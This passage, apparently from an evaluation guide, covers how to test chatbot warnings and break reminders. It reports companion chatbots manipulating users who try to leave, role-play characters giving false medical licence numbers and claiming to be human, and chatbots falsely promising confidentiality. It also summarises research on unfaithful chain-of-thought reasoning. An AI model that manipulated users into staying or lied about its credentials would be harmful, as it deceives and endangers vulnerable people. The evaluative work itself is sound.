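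Participants' ratings of their feelings linked the hint's effect to curiosity. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies prolonged conversations, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the emotions, and asked about emotions only after the conversation ended.

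Holding the user back and claiming to be hurt also made people more inclined to quit the app, criticize it to others and think it deserved a lawsuit, while the hint had no measurable effect on any of these. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find bad replies might therefore remove the offensive ones and keep the hint, which holds people longest. Coders who look only for replies that sound needy or controlling can likewise miss polite hooks, such as Reply B's question about the message.

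### Where the tactics come from

In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimizing the model, from developers' instructions or from a side effect of fine-tuning. The characters are another possible source. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written to be possessive would object to a goodbye regardless of what behavior the company had rewarded.

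Comparing the apps doesn't settle it. Chai's developers had published a method for making conversations up to 70% longer, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that manipulated users. Flourish didn't manipulate users, which suggests that a company's aims matter, but it is only one app. The researchers also started their conversations with Chai and Flourish through developer interfaces and set up the others in the apps, which could explain part of the difference. An operator could find out more by giving the same character description to versions of the model saved before and after engagement training, then comparing how they respond to a goodbye.

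### Labels that the character contradicts

A product's fixed notices can also conflict with what its model writes. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI over a character called Emilie, whose description on the site read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that an investigator told Emilie he felt sad and unmotivated and asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania. She said she was and gave an invalid licence number. She also claimed to have attended medical school in London. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

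Character.AI declined to discuss the lawsuit. A spokesperson said its characters were fictional and meant for entertainment, and that it had taken "robust steps to make that clear", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform was still running.

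In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, the reporter White (2026) tried ten companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five of them also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. Many of the role-playing sites prominently label everything the AI writes as fiction, while others put a similar disclaimer in their terms of service.

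The Replika companion in White's test first said it couldn't give medical advice and recommended seeing a healthcare provider. After White told the companion that it was a doctor, it gave a licence number. A coder who read only the first answer would have recorded a good referral.

A chatbot's promises can also conflict with the company's policies. In a June 2025 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups allege that "therapist" chatbots on two platforms told users their conversations were confidential, although both companies' policies allowed them to use the chats for purposes such as marketing. One of these chatbots also claimed to be human as well as qualified by saying it had worked in therapy since 1999, in residential care and shelters.

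The companies have a reasonable defence. Kindroid, whose characters also gave White false numbers, compared a made-up licence to any other detail a model invents for a role. Someone who has just told a chatbot to play a doctor knows the doctor isn't real. That defence is weaker for Emilie, because another user had created her and the investigator was asking about a fact outside the story.

A coder should record who created the character and whether the user was still playing along. The evaluator can test each character twice, once with the user staying in the story and once with the user asking, "I need a real answer: are you a human doctor?" If the character still claims to be a human doctor the second time, it contradicts the label when the label matters most.

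### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to his parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, he had started using ChatGPT the previous September, mainly for schoolwork. In the lawsuit, OpenAI and the family describe the same conversations with very different counts.

Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT moved from helping him with homework to discussing suicide with him and validating his plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family alleged in their original complaint that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

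OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that these referrals were to crisis resources and people he trusted. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that went back several years before he used it. In a separate statement, OpenAI said the family's original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

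No court has decided between these accounts. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records up to 25 October 2026 and found no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

Both counts could be accurate, but neither measures whether the referrals agreed with the rest of the conversation. The 1,275 mentions are also a poor measure of harm, since a sentence recommending a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention. An evaluator with the full transcript would record whether the replies around each referral supported it or worked against it. If they supported 90 of 100 referrals, the company's figure would mean something quite different than if they worked against 90.

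In their amended complaint of October 2025, the family's lawyers also allege that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. TIME reports that in July 2022 OpenAI instructed the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI instead instructed it that it "should not change or quit the conversation", but also that it should not encourage self-harm.

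The new wording doesn't prove the motive, because there is a caring reason to keep talking to someone in distress. But it made consistency more important, because a chatbot that keeps talking has more room to contradict itself than one that flatly refuses. Its later replies have to agree with its referrals.

### Deleting the warning and regenerating the advice

Coding can show that a warning conflicts with the advice, but not whether the warning influenced the advice. To test for influence, the evaluator can take a reply that opens with a warning, make two versions of its beginning, one with the warning and one without, and have the model complete each version many times. A grader who can't see the warning then judges only the advice, because a stern opening could make the same advice look more cautious.

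Suppose a user asks about putting $20,000 of emergency savings into a single company's shares. The reply begins "You could lose most of this money" and continues with advice. The evaluator generates 200 completions of each version and counts how many help the user invest the whole sum. The numbers are invented:

| Version | Completions | Help invest everything |
|---|---|---|
| Warning kept | 200 | 124 (62%) |
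| Warning deleted | 200 | 130 (65%) |
| – model wrote a new warning later | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| – no warning returned | 120 | 90 (75%) |

Deleting the warning seems to change the advice by three percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the warning could have no influence or a modest one. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 2,000 completions of each version.

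But the model put a warning back in 80 of the 200 replies from which the evaluator had deleted it, and including those 80 makes the difference between the two groups look smaller. Of the 120 replies that had no warning, 75% helped the user invest everything, 13 percentage points more than among the replies that kept it.

That figure may be too high because the two groups are no longer comparable. The model may have left out the second warning in the replies where it was already heading towards risky advice. It is better to delete the warning whenever it reappears and have the model continue from that point, so that every completion stays in the comparison.

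*Thought Branches* (2025) studies models that write out their reasoning before answering. When researchers remove a sentence from that reasoning, its idea often comes back later, so they measure its "resilience", or how many times they have to intervene to keep it out. *Thought Anchors* (2025) shows that replacement sentences often serve the same purpose as the originals. Sentences that manage uncertainty, the type most similar to a warning, were usually replaced by others of the same type. An evaluator should therefore check whether a replacement's meaning has changed, not just its wording.

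A third version of the reply that opens with a neutral sentence, such as "Thanks for the details", would show whether the warning's content matters or any opening sentence has the same effect. The evaluator should also repeat the test on many different requests.

If deleting the warning makes no difference, the evaluator should look at the advice. If the model helps users invest everything 62% of the time with or without the warning, its advice is inconsistent with the warning. If it never does so, it doesn't need the warning to keep its advice safe, but the warning could still inform the user. Deleting the warning might also make the advice more careful, if the model had learned that it could help with risky requests as long as it added a disclaimer.

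The position of the warning determines what the test can detect. A model writes from beginning to end, so a disclaimer in the last line can't affect the advice above it. To test whether it affects later advice, the evaluator should make one copy of the conversation with the disclaimer and one without, add the same user message to both and compare the model's next replies. This method also works with commercial models that don't let outsiders supply the beginning of a reply, as long as they accept an edited conversation history. A label that appears on the screen but not in the text the model reads can't influence its advice.

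### Earlier tests of stated reasoning

The deletion test adapts a method from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on that reasoning or whether the model would have given the same answer without it. They collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, then cut each sample off after each sentence in turn to see what the model would answer.

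The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Its influence on the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. In further experiments, larger and more capable models relied less on their stated reasoning on most tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a warning's influence on investment advice will carry over to medical advice, or to the next version of the model.

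In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, the correct reasoning led to 7.2%. After they changed a figure, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning. An evaluator can do the same with a warning by changing "You could lose most of this money" to "This is a fairly safe investment". If the advice stays the same, it depends little on the model's stated assessment of the risk.

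They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to check whether just having more text before the answer helped, and found no gain in accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit did not depend on its exact wording. They cautioned that each test rules out one way the reasoning could be misleading but doesn't prove that it is faithful. Similarly, a warning that passes the deletion test influences the advice, but the advice can still be bad.

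*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) looks at where in the text a change has the most effect. It corrupts reasoning steps at different positions and examines the model's internal activity as well as its answers. It defines a "reasoning horizon" as the point at which a step has its greatest influence. This suggests trying the same warning at several places in a reply before deciding that it has no influence.

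### Recognizing harm and acting on it

Research on refusals suggests how a model could write an accurate warning and then ignore it. Researchers record a model's internal activity as it reads harmful and harmless requests, then subtract the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The result is a "direction", a pattern of activity that is stronger when a request is harmful. They can find a direction for refusal in a similar way and compare the two.

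*HARC* (2026) examined two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that they represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some of the layers through which they process text. In the Llama model, the two diverged most in the late layers. The paper reports the same structure across five model families. A model can therefore contain the information that a request is harmful and still not refuse it.

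*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examines why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages for which they had little training data. It concludes that the models still represent harmfulness internally but fail to act on it. The researchers first test whether they can read harmfulness from a model's internal activity, then add or remove the direction that represents it to see whether refusals change. An evaluator could confuse these two tests, which are like finding a warning in a reply and then deleting it.

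Neither paper tested warnings that appear alongside advice, and deciding whether to refuse is simpler than deciding how cautious an investment plan should be. The papers do make it plausible that one part of a model's processing could produce the warning while another produces the advice. To find out whether this happens in a particular product, an evaluator still has to run the deletion test.

Even a clear result from that test concerns only the model's text. The sentence "You could lose most of this money" might stop a user from investing even if the model's advice is the same without it. A user might also ignore a warning that makes the advice much more careful, along with the advice itself. Only a test on users, preferably a randomized one, can show how users respond.

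## Test whether the behaviour changes what people do

A randomized trial can show whether a break reminder changes how long people chat. Operators can run such trials on their own products, as TikTok did with its time prompt, and outside researchers can run smaller ones with volunteers.

### A five-arm trial of a break reminder

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should choose one primary outcome, to avoid trying twenty measures and reporting only the one that improved. For a break reminder, a sensible choice is average minutes of chatting per person per day over the next four weeks. The length of the current session is easier to measure, but it doesn't show whether a user who logs off at 1 a.m. returns at 1:20. Sleep, use after midnight and total screen time can be secondary outcomes.

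The operator should randomly assign each user, rather than each session, to get the reminder or not. If the same user got the reminder on Monday but not on Tuesday, Monday's reminder could affect Tuesday's session, and the operator couldn't tell whether reminders lose their effect over a month. Each user's assignment should apply on all their devices and any other accounts the operator can link to them.

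Each user should enter the trial on first reaching the reminder's threshold, such as 90 minutes of activity within three hours, because users who never chat that long will never see the reminder. From then on, the trial should count all of that user's chatting, including on days below the threshold, because the reminder may be why the user chatted less on those days.

The trial has five arms:

- **Nothing.** The chat continues, and the system logs when a reminder would have appeared.
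- **Neutral pop-up.** A box of the same size, with the same buttons, mentions something unrelated to breaks, such as how to search old chats.
- **Reminder.** The box suggests a break.
- **Reminder with a forced delay.** The button for continuing doesn't work for the first ten seconds.
- **Hard stop.** The chat closes for 15 minutes.

Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
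|---|---|
| Neutral pop-up and nothing | The effect of any interruption |
| Reminder and neutral pop-up | The effect of the advice to take a break |
| Forced delay and reminder | The effect of having to wait ten seconds |
| Hard stop and forced delay | The effect of losing the choice to continue, together with a longer wait |
| Reminder and nothing | The causal effect of the whole reminder |

If the neutral pop-up reduces chatting as much as the reminder does, the reduction comes from the interruption and the advice adds nothing to it. The operator could then rewrite the text without losing the effect, but should be careful about making the pop-up less intrusive.

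A hard stop could be dangerous for someone in crisis. The operator should screen for signs of risk before assigning anyone to a group, and suspend the pop-ups and stops in any conversation where such signs appear later. Users who first show signs after assignment stay in the analysis, so the groups remain comparable.

The analysis should compare everyone assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to another, including people who switched the reminder off or stopped using the chatbot. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, by Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, illustrates why this matters with a study of Detox, an iPhone app that interrupts long stretches of scrolling. Of the app's 472 daily users, 252 had switched the interruptions off or set the limit so high that they never appeared. The researchers randomly assigned 138 of the 252 to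 receive a suggestion to turn the interruptions back on, and 63 accepted.

Among those 63 people, the rate of interaction with the interruptions rose by 36.3 percentage points relative to the control group. But they had already set shorter limits than the people who refused, so they may have been more ready to change. If the suggestion had no effect on those who refused, the rise across all 138 people was about 17 points, which is a better estimate of what an operator would gain by sending the suggestion to everyone.

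### How many people the trial needs

A standard approximation gives the number of people in each arm:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people differ from one another, and δ is the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ.

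If daily use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, detecting a 5-minute change takes 16 × 2,500/25 = 1,600 people per arm, or 8,000 in total. Detecting a 1-minute change takes 40,000 per arm, or 200,000 in total, and only an operator could run a trial that large.

The figure of 1,600 people per arm assumes one comparison. An evaluator who makes four comparisons and divides the 5% risk among them needs about 2,200 people per arm. Data on each person's earlier use can reduce the number. If use before the trial has a correlation of 0.8 with use during it, adjusting for earlier use removes 64% of the variance, and each arm needs 576 people instead of 1,600.

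Recruiting people who never reach the threshold increases the required sample size even more. If the operator assigned all its users but only 10% ever reached the threshold, a 5-minute effect on those people would average half a minute across everyone assigned, and the trial would need 160,000 people per arm.

The standard deviation has to come from the product's own usage data. Fifty minutes is realistic for social media. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026), a trial of social media reminders, the standard deviation of daily use ranged from 34 to 62 minutes. But people may use a chatbot much less. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and they averaged 5.32 minutes,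 so a 5-minute reduction would have almost ended their use.

A detectable effect may still be too small to matter. With 40,000 people per arm, a trial could find that the reminder cuts use by 1 minute a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.7 minutes. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a reduction of less than 5 minutes wasn't worth the interruption, this result would show that the reminder is cosmetic for average daily use. If a trial with 100 people per arm found a 2-minute reduction, its margin of error would be about 14 minutes, so the reminder could do nothing or cut use by a quarter of an hour a day.

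An average reduction of 1 minute could also mean that 2% of users chat for 50 minutes less and everyone else changes nothing. If those 2% were the people still awake at 4 a.m., the reminder would be worth keeping. The evaluator should therefore define such groups before the trial by their earlier behaviour, such as frequent use after midnight in the previous month.

### Which part of an interruption works

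OpenAI's announcements of its break reminder report no trial, but researchers have tested similar interruptions on phones. The most useful study for choosing the arms is Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. People install one sec to cut down on other apps. When they try to open Instagram, for example, a pop-up makes them wait a few seconds, shows a message encouraging them to reconsider and offers a way to back out.

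In a six-week field study with 280 people, users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app. They made 37% fewer attempts after six weeks than in the first week. Overall, the number of times they opened the apps fell by 57%. These people wanted to use their phones less, and the study compared them with their own first week, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

The researchers then tested the effect of each of the pop-up's three parts in an online experiment with 500 people, measuring how often participants watched real viral video clips. The option to back out reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message did not.

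ChatGPT's original reminder was mainly a message and lacked the part that worked best in the experiment, a labelled way to leave. An operator could test an "End chat" button by giving it to a random half of the users in both the neutral pop-up arm and the reminder arm. If only the reminder had the button, the operator could mistake the button's effect for an effect of the advice.

The results may not fully carry over. Declining to start a video is probably easier than leaving a conversation halfway through, and a message that mentions the user's early start tomorrow might work better than a generic one. Still, the results are some evidence against an operator relying on the wording alone.

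Delays make minutes of use harder to interpret. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people writing tasks with six chatbots that were deliberately awkward to use. One hid its answer again after 15 seconds, and another limited every answer to a single sentence. They wanted people to think more, not chat less, and all six chatbots made the tasks take longer. A forced delay in a break reminder can likewise lengthen a session simply because the user is waiting, so the evaluator should subtract the waiting time from the minutes of use.

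Hard stops probably work better than notifications in the short run. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts outperformed notifications, though users often found rigid limits frustrating. *Gradual Interventions* warns that an interruption can become less effective over time because people resist it, while too little friction is easy to ignore. A hard stop could therefore have the largest effect in the first week but no longer by the fourth, as people switch it off. If they move to another chatbot instead, the operator's own figures will overstate the hard stop's effect.

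### A trial of reminders to stop scrolling

Mertens and colleagues tested Wellspent, an app that is closer to a break reminder than the one sec app is, because it interrupts people already using an app. Users choose which social media apps they find hard to put down and set a time limit for them. When they exceed the limit, a full-screen reminder lets them quit or continue.

The researchers randomly assigned 70 iPhone users to get these reminders or to use their phones as usual. They report that after three weeks the reminders had cut daily use of each person's most problematic app by about 29 minutes compared with the control group. The primary outcome, a questionnaire score for compulsive social media use, did not improve significantly.

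The 29-minute figure may be too high. Only 45 of the 70 people supplied figures for their time on the app. Among them, average use fell from 77 minutes a day to 46 in the reminder group and rose from 59 to 63 in the control group. The reminder group ended 17 minutes below the control group but had started 18 minutes above it. Some people in the reminder group may have had an unusually heavy first week and then returned to normal.

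The reminders were also very frequent. The group of 35 received 19,522 in one week, more than 500 each. A chatbot's reminder that appears only after 90 minutes gives people far fewer chances to stop, and they don't choose its timing or wording. The trial makes it plausible that reminders can shorten use when people want them and set them up themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they work when a company switches them on for everybody.

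### Habituation

An effect in the first week may not last. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* tested gentle prompts that used the iPhone's built-in features, and people's old habits began to return after a few days.

In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million interruptions from 1,039 existing users of one sec, who had used it for 13.4 weeks on average. Over time, people tried to open the apps less often, but they also backed out of a smaller share of their attempts.

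The falling share looks like habituation, and one user said that waiting for the app to open had become routine. The share could also have fallen because one sec stopped people from opening Instagram out of habit, so that most of the remaining attempts had a purpose and people had good reason to continue. Some users described this. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much each explanation contributed.

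A trial can show whether a reminder is wearing off by comparing total weekly use between people who get the reminder and people who don't. If use in the two groups converges, the reminder is wearing off. If use stays lower in the reminder group while more people press "Keep chatting", the reminder still works, but an operator that looked only at the clicks would conclude that it didn't.

After four weeks, the operator can also start giving the reminder to a random half of the arm that has had no reminder, and leave the other half as a control group. Suppose that in week five, people who just got the reminder use the chatbot 6 minutes less per day than the control group, but people who have had it from the start use it only 1 minute less. Then habituation has probably removed most of the effect. A new model or a school holiday can't explain the difference, because everyone is using the same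 version in the same week.

Time away from the reminder may restore some of its effect. About 27% of one sec's users stopped using it for more than two days at least once. When they came back, they tried to open their apps very often at first, but the number of attempts soon dropped again. An operator could test a reminder that appears only in alternate weeks.

### Use that moves elsewhere and clicks that mean little

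A person who closes ChatGPT at midnight may reopen it at six or continue the conversation with a different chatbot. Measuring use over whole days and weeks will count the session at six. To detect a switch to another app, the evaluator has to ask a sample of users to share their phones' screen-time records. Users should agree to this before being assigned to a group, because those annoyed by a hard stop might be less willing to share.

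Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hard stop cuts use of the chatbot by 20 minutes a day but raises use of other chatbots by 15. Total chatbot use then falls by only 5 minutes, and the other chatbots may have weaker safeguards. Mertens and colleagues measured only each person's most problematic app, so their participants could have spent some of the saved time on other apps.

Clicks are easier to collect than any of this, but they don't show whether a reminder changed what people did. In the Wellspent trial, people accepted about a third of reminders, meaning that they didn't dismiss the reminder and continue within a minute. Some of those people were presumably about to stop anyway. A user who presses "This was helpful" on ChatGPT's reminder has expressed approval but may keep chatting. Neither measure can replace a comparison with people who saw no reminder.

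### Wording that changes how people use an answer

Tests of a disclaimer usually measure whether people rely on an answer they should have doubted. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some got no help. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right exactly half the time. One group saw only confident answers. In a second group, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

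| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Desire to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. An exploratory analysis linked the gain to fewer people accepting wrong answers. The researchers added hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The hedges may have made people more careful in general, since those who saw first-person hedges were almost as accurate on the unhedged answers (73.6%) as on the hedged ones (75.7%).

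But the first-person hedge, the only wording that clearly improved people's answers, also made them less keen to use the system. An operator that chose between the versions by asking people whether they would use them again would drop that hedge. It would keep the impersonal hedge, because people liked it as much as having no hedge.

The experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones. The two did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, and people in the impersonal group agreed with hedged answers much less often than with unhedged ones (70.9% against 84.7%). The benefit depends on the AI being wrong half the time. Adding hedges at random to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time could make people doubt many correct answers. The session lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether people would still notice the hedge after a month.

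Stronger wording can have a much bigger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced in different ways:

| Introduction to the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

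All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between 0% and 4% means little. The gap between 4% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The hedges that Kim and colleagues tested may have had less effect partly because their AI went on to give an explanation with linked sources, which gave people other grounds for agreeing.

Both studies tested statements of doubt about a particular answer. The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" describes the system and is equally true of its good and bad answers. The studies therefore show that a few words can change what people do, but they don't show that the disclaimers that have largely disappeared from medical answers protected anyone.

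People are poor judges of how such wording affects them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the AI's linked sources for 64–72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources.

*The Transparency Trap*, a survey by Todkar (2026), has the same problem in a more obvious form. In it, 52 people rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold disclaimers at the end of the text and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect. Some respondents said disclaimers made the AI seem honest and therefore more trustworthy, which would be worrying if it were common. But the survey was small and recorded only opinions, so it is weak evidence of what disclaimers do.

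### Four weeks with a chatbot

A reminder could shorten chats without making people better off, so the evaluator has to follow people for weeks and ask about their lives. The trial by Fang and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is a good model. The researchers followed 981 people for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked).

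The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that causes harm). At the end of the study, people who had chatted longer each day were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their levels at the start.

This doesn't mean that chatting less would have made them less lonely, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and topic but not the extra time people spent. Someone having a bad month might have both chatted more and felt lonelier. A break-reminder trial could test whether chatting less helps, because it would randomly prompt some people to do so. If the reminder cut their use substantially but their loneliness didn't change, chatting more would seem less likely to cause loneliness.

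Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the small average fall in loneliness came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the time of year. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoided this problem by assigning some people to the companion app Replika and others to an activity without a chatbot. In a reminder trial, the group that gets no reminder provides the same kind of comparison.

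The researchers also told people to chat every day. A reminder trial can't do that, because the amount people chat is its outcome. Their main analysis held daily use constant when comparing the groups, although the type of chatbot affected use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day by text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Holding use constant in a reminder trial would remove the effect the reminder is meant to have.

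Questionnaires need large samples too. Loneliness scores ran from 1 to 4 with a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 950 people per group. The nine groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 109 people. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would considerably reduce the number needed, because it strongly predicted loneliness at the end.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a later paper on the same trial, also asked people whether they would turn to an AI in various scenarios, and whether they would turn to a person. The same questions could show whether a month of break reminders leads people back to their friends or only makes them use one app less.

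### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

The reminders that New York and California require are harder to evaluate because they could distress isolated people, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn. Fang and colleagues' findings are consistent with both harm and benefit. Participants who saw the chatbot as a friend spent less time with people and were more dependent on it, so a reminder that weakened this feeling might help. But those who felt empathy towards the chatbot were less lonely, and a reminder might make them lonelier. Both results are correlations from questionnaires at the end of the study, and the researchers treat them as ideas to test.

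Lonely people may be affected most, for better or worse. The Replika trial set out to test whether people with a stronger desire for connection see the chatbot as more human, and whether those who do are more affected by it socially. An evaluator should measure loneliness and attachment before assigning participants to groups, and plan to report results separately for lonely and attached users.

The trial could compare no reminder, a neutral pop-up, the reminder "You are talking to an AI", and the same reminder with a suggestion to contact a friend. At the start, the evaluator should ask participants whether they think they are talking to a human. If 99% already know that they aren't, almost no one will learn anything from the reminder, though it could still change how they feel. The outcomes should include distress on the same evening, and dependence and contact with other people after four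 weeks.

Someone independent of the company should check the distress scores during the trial and be able to stop an arm that is making people feel worse. Where the law requires the reminder, the operator can't withhold it from anyone. It can still randomly vary the wording, or compare the legal minimum with more frequent reminders to see whether repetition helps or upsets people.

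## Find out how the operator judged the feature

A company has often tested its break reminder and decided to keep it before an outsider asks whether it works. How the company made that decision is evidence of whether the reminder works. If the company would withdraw or weaken a reminder that reduced use, it would keep only reminders that hardly reduce use.

Suppose a team tests four versions of a break reminder, which cut daily use by 1%, 4%, 12% and 30%, and the company sends back any version that cuts use by more than 10%. Only the two weakest can launch, even if everyone involved wants the reminder to work. Product teams often apply such limits to every change they make, because a sudden drop in use usually means a bug or an irritating design. But a break reminder is meant to reduce use, so the limit works against it.

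The evaluator needs the answers to four questions:

- What counted as success? A target such as "20% fewer sessions after midnight" can be missed. Good press coverage can arrive whether or not anybody takes a break.
- How much lost use would the company accept? That amount is a ceiling on how well the reminder can work.
- Was the feature on by default? If not, its effect depends on how many people find it and want it.
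- Did the company publish the result, including how many people used the feature?

The standard a company used to judge its reminders shows which kind its decisions favoured. Knowing the standard can't replace a randomized trial, since a company with a poor one may still release a reminder that works. The fullest evidence of these standards so far comes from social media companies, because lawsuits have made their internal documents public.

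### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen-time limit for minors. The limit is a prompt that users can easily bypass or disable. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024 and blacked out the parts of its complaint that drew on TikTok's internal documents. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the hidden text. A state judge then sealed the whole complaint. The details below are Kentucky's allegations, and most of the recovered text summarizes TikTok's documents rather than reproducing them.

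According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that TikTok measured the prompt's success in three ways, none of which was a reduction in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". Allyn and colleagues quote a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

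Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, and that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the prompt only on condition that its effect on the company's "core metrics" was minimal. In a TikTok experiment, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. According to the complaint, the company did not then try to make the prompt more effective.

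A 10% cut would have left teenagers at about 98 minutes a day. If the prompt had limited every teenager to the advertised 60 minutes, average use would have fallen by at least 45%. TikTok therefore planned to reconsider the design if it achieved even a quarter of that reduction.

"Revisit" may have had a more innocent meaning, which was to check whether the prompt had a fault or was driving people away. The prompt's effect also came nowhere near the threshold, so the threshold can't explain why the effect was so weak. It is more telling that TikTok had reportedly planned what to do if the prompt worked too well, but apparently not what to do if it hardly worked.

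TikTok's spokesperson, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also listed default screen-time limits among the safeguards the company had introduced voluntarily. His statement included no other figure for the prompt's effect.

### Instagram's Take a Break

Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021. If teenagers turned it on, a pop-up suggested a pause once they had used the app for a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the feature in a blog post the day before he testified to Congress about young people's mental health. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, he said in the post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on.

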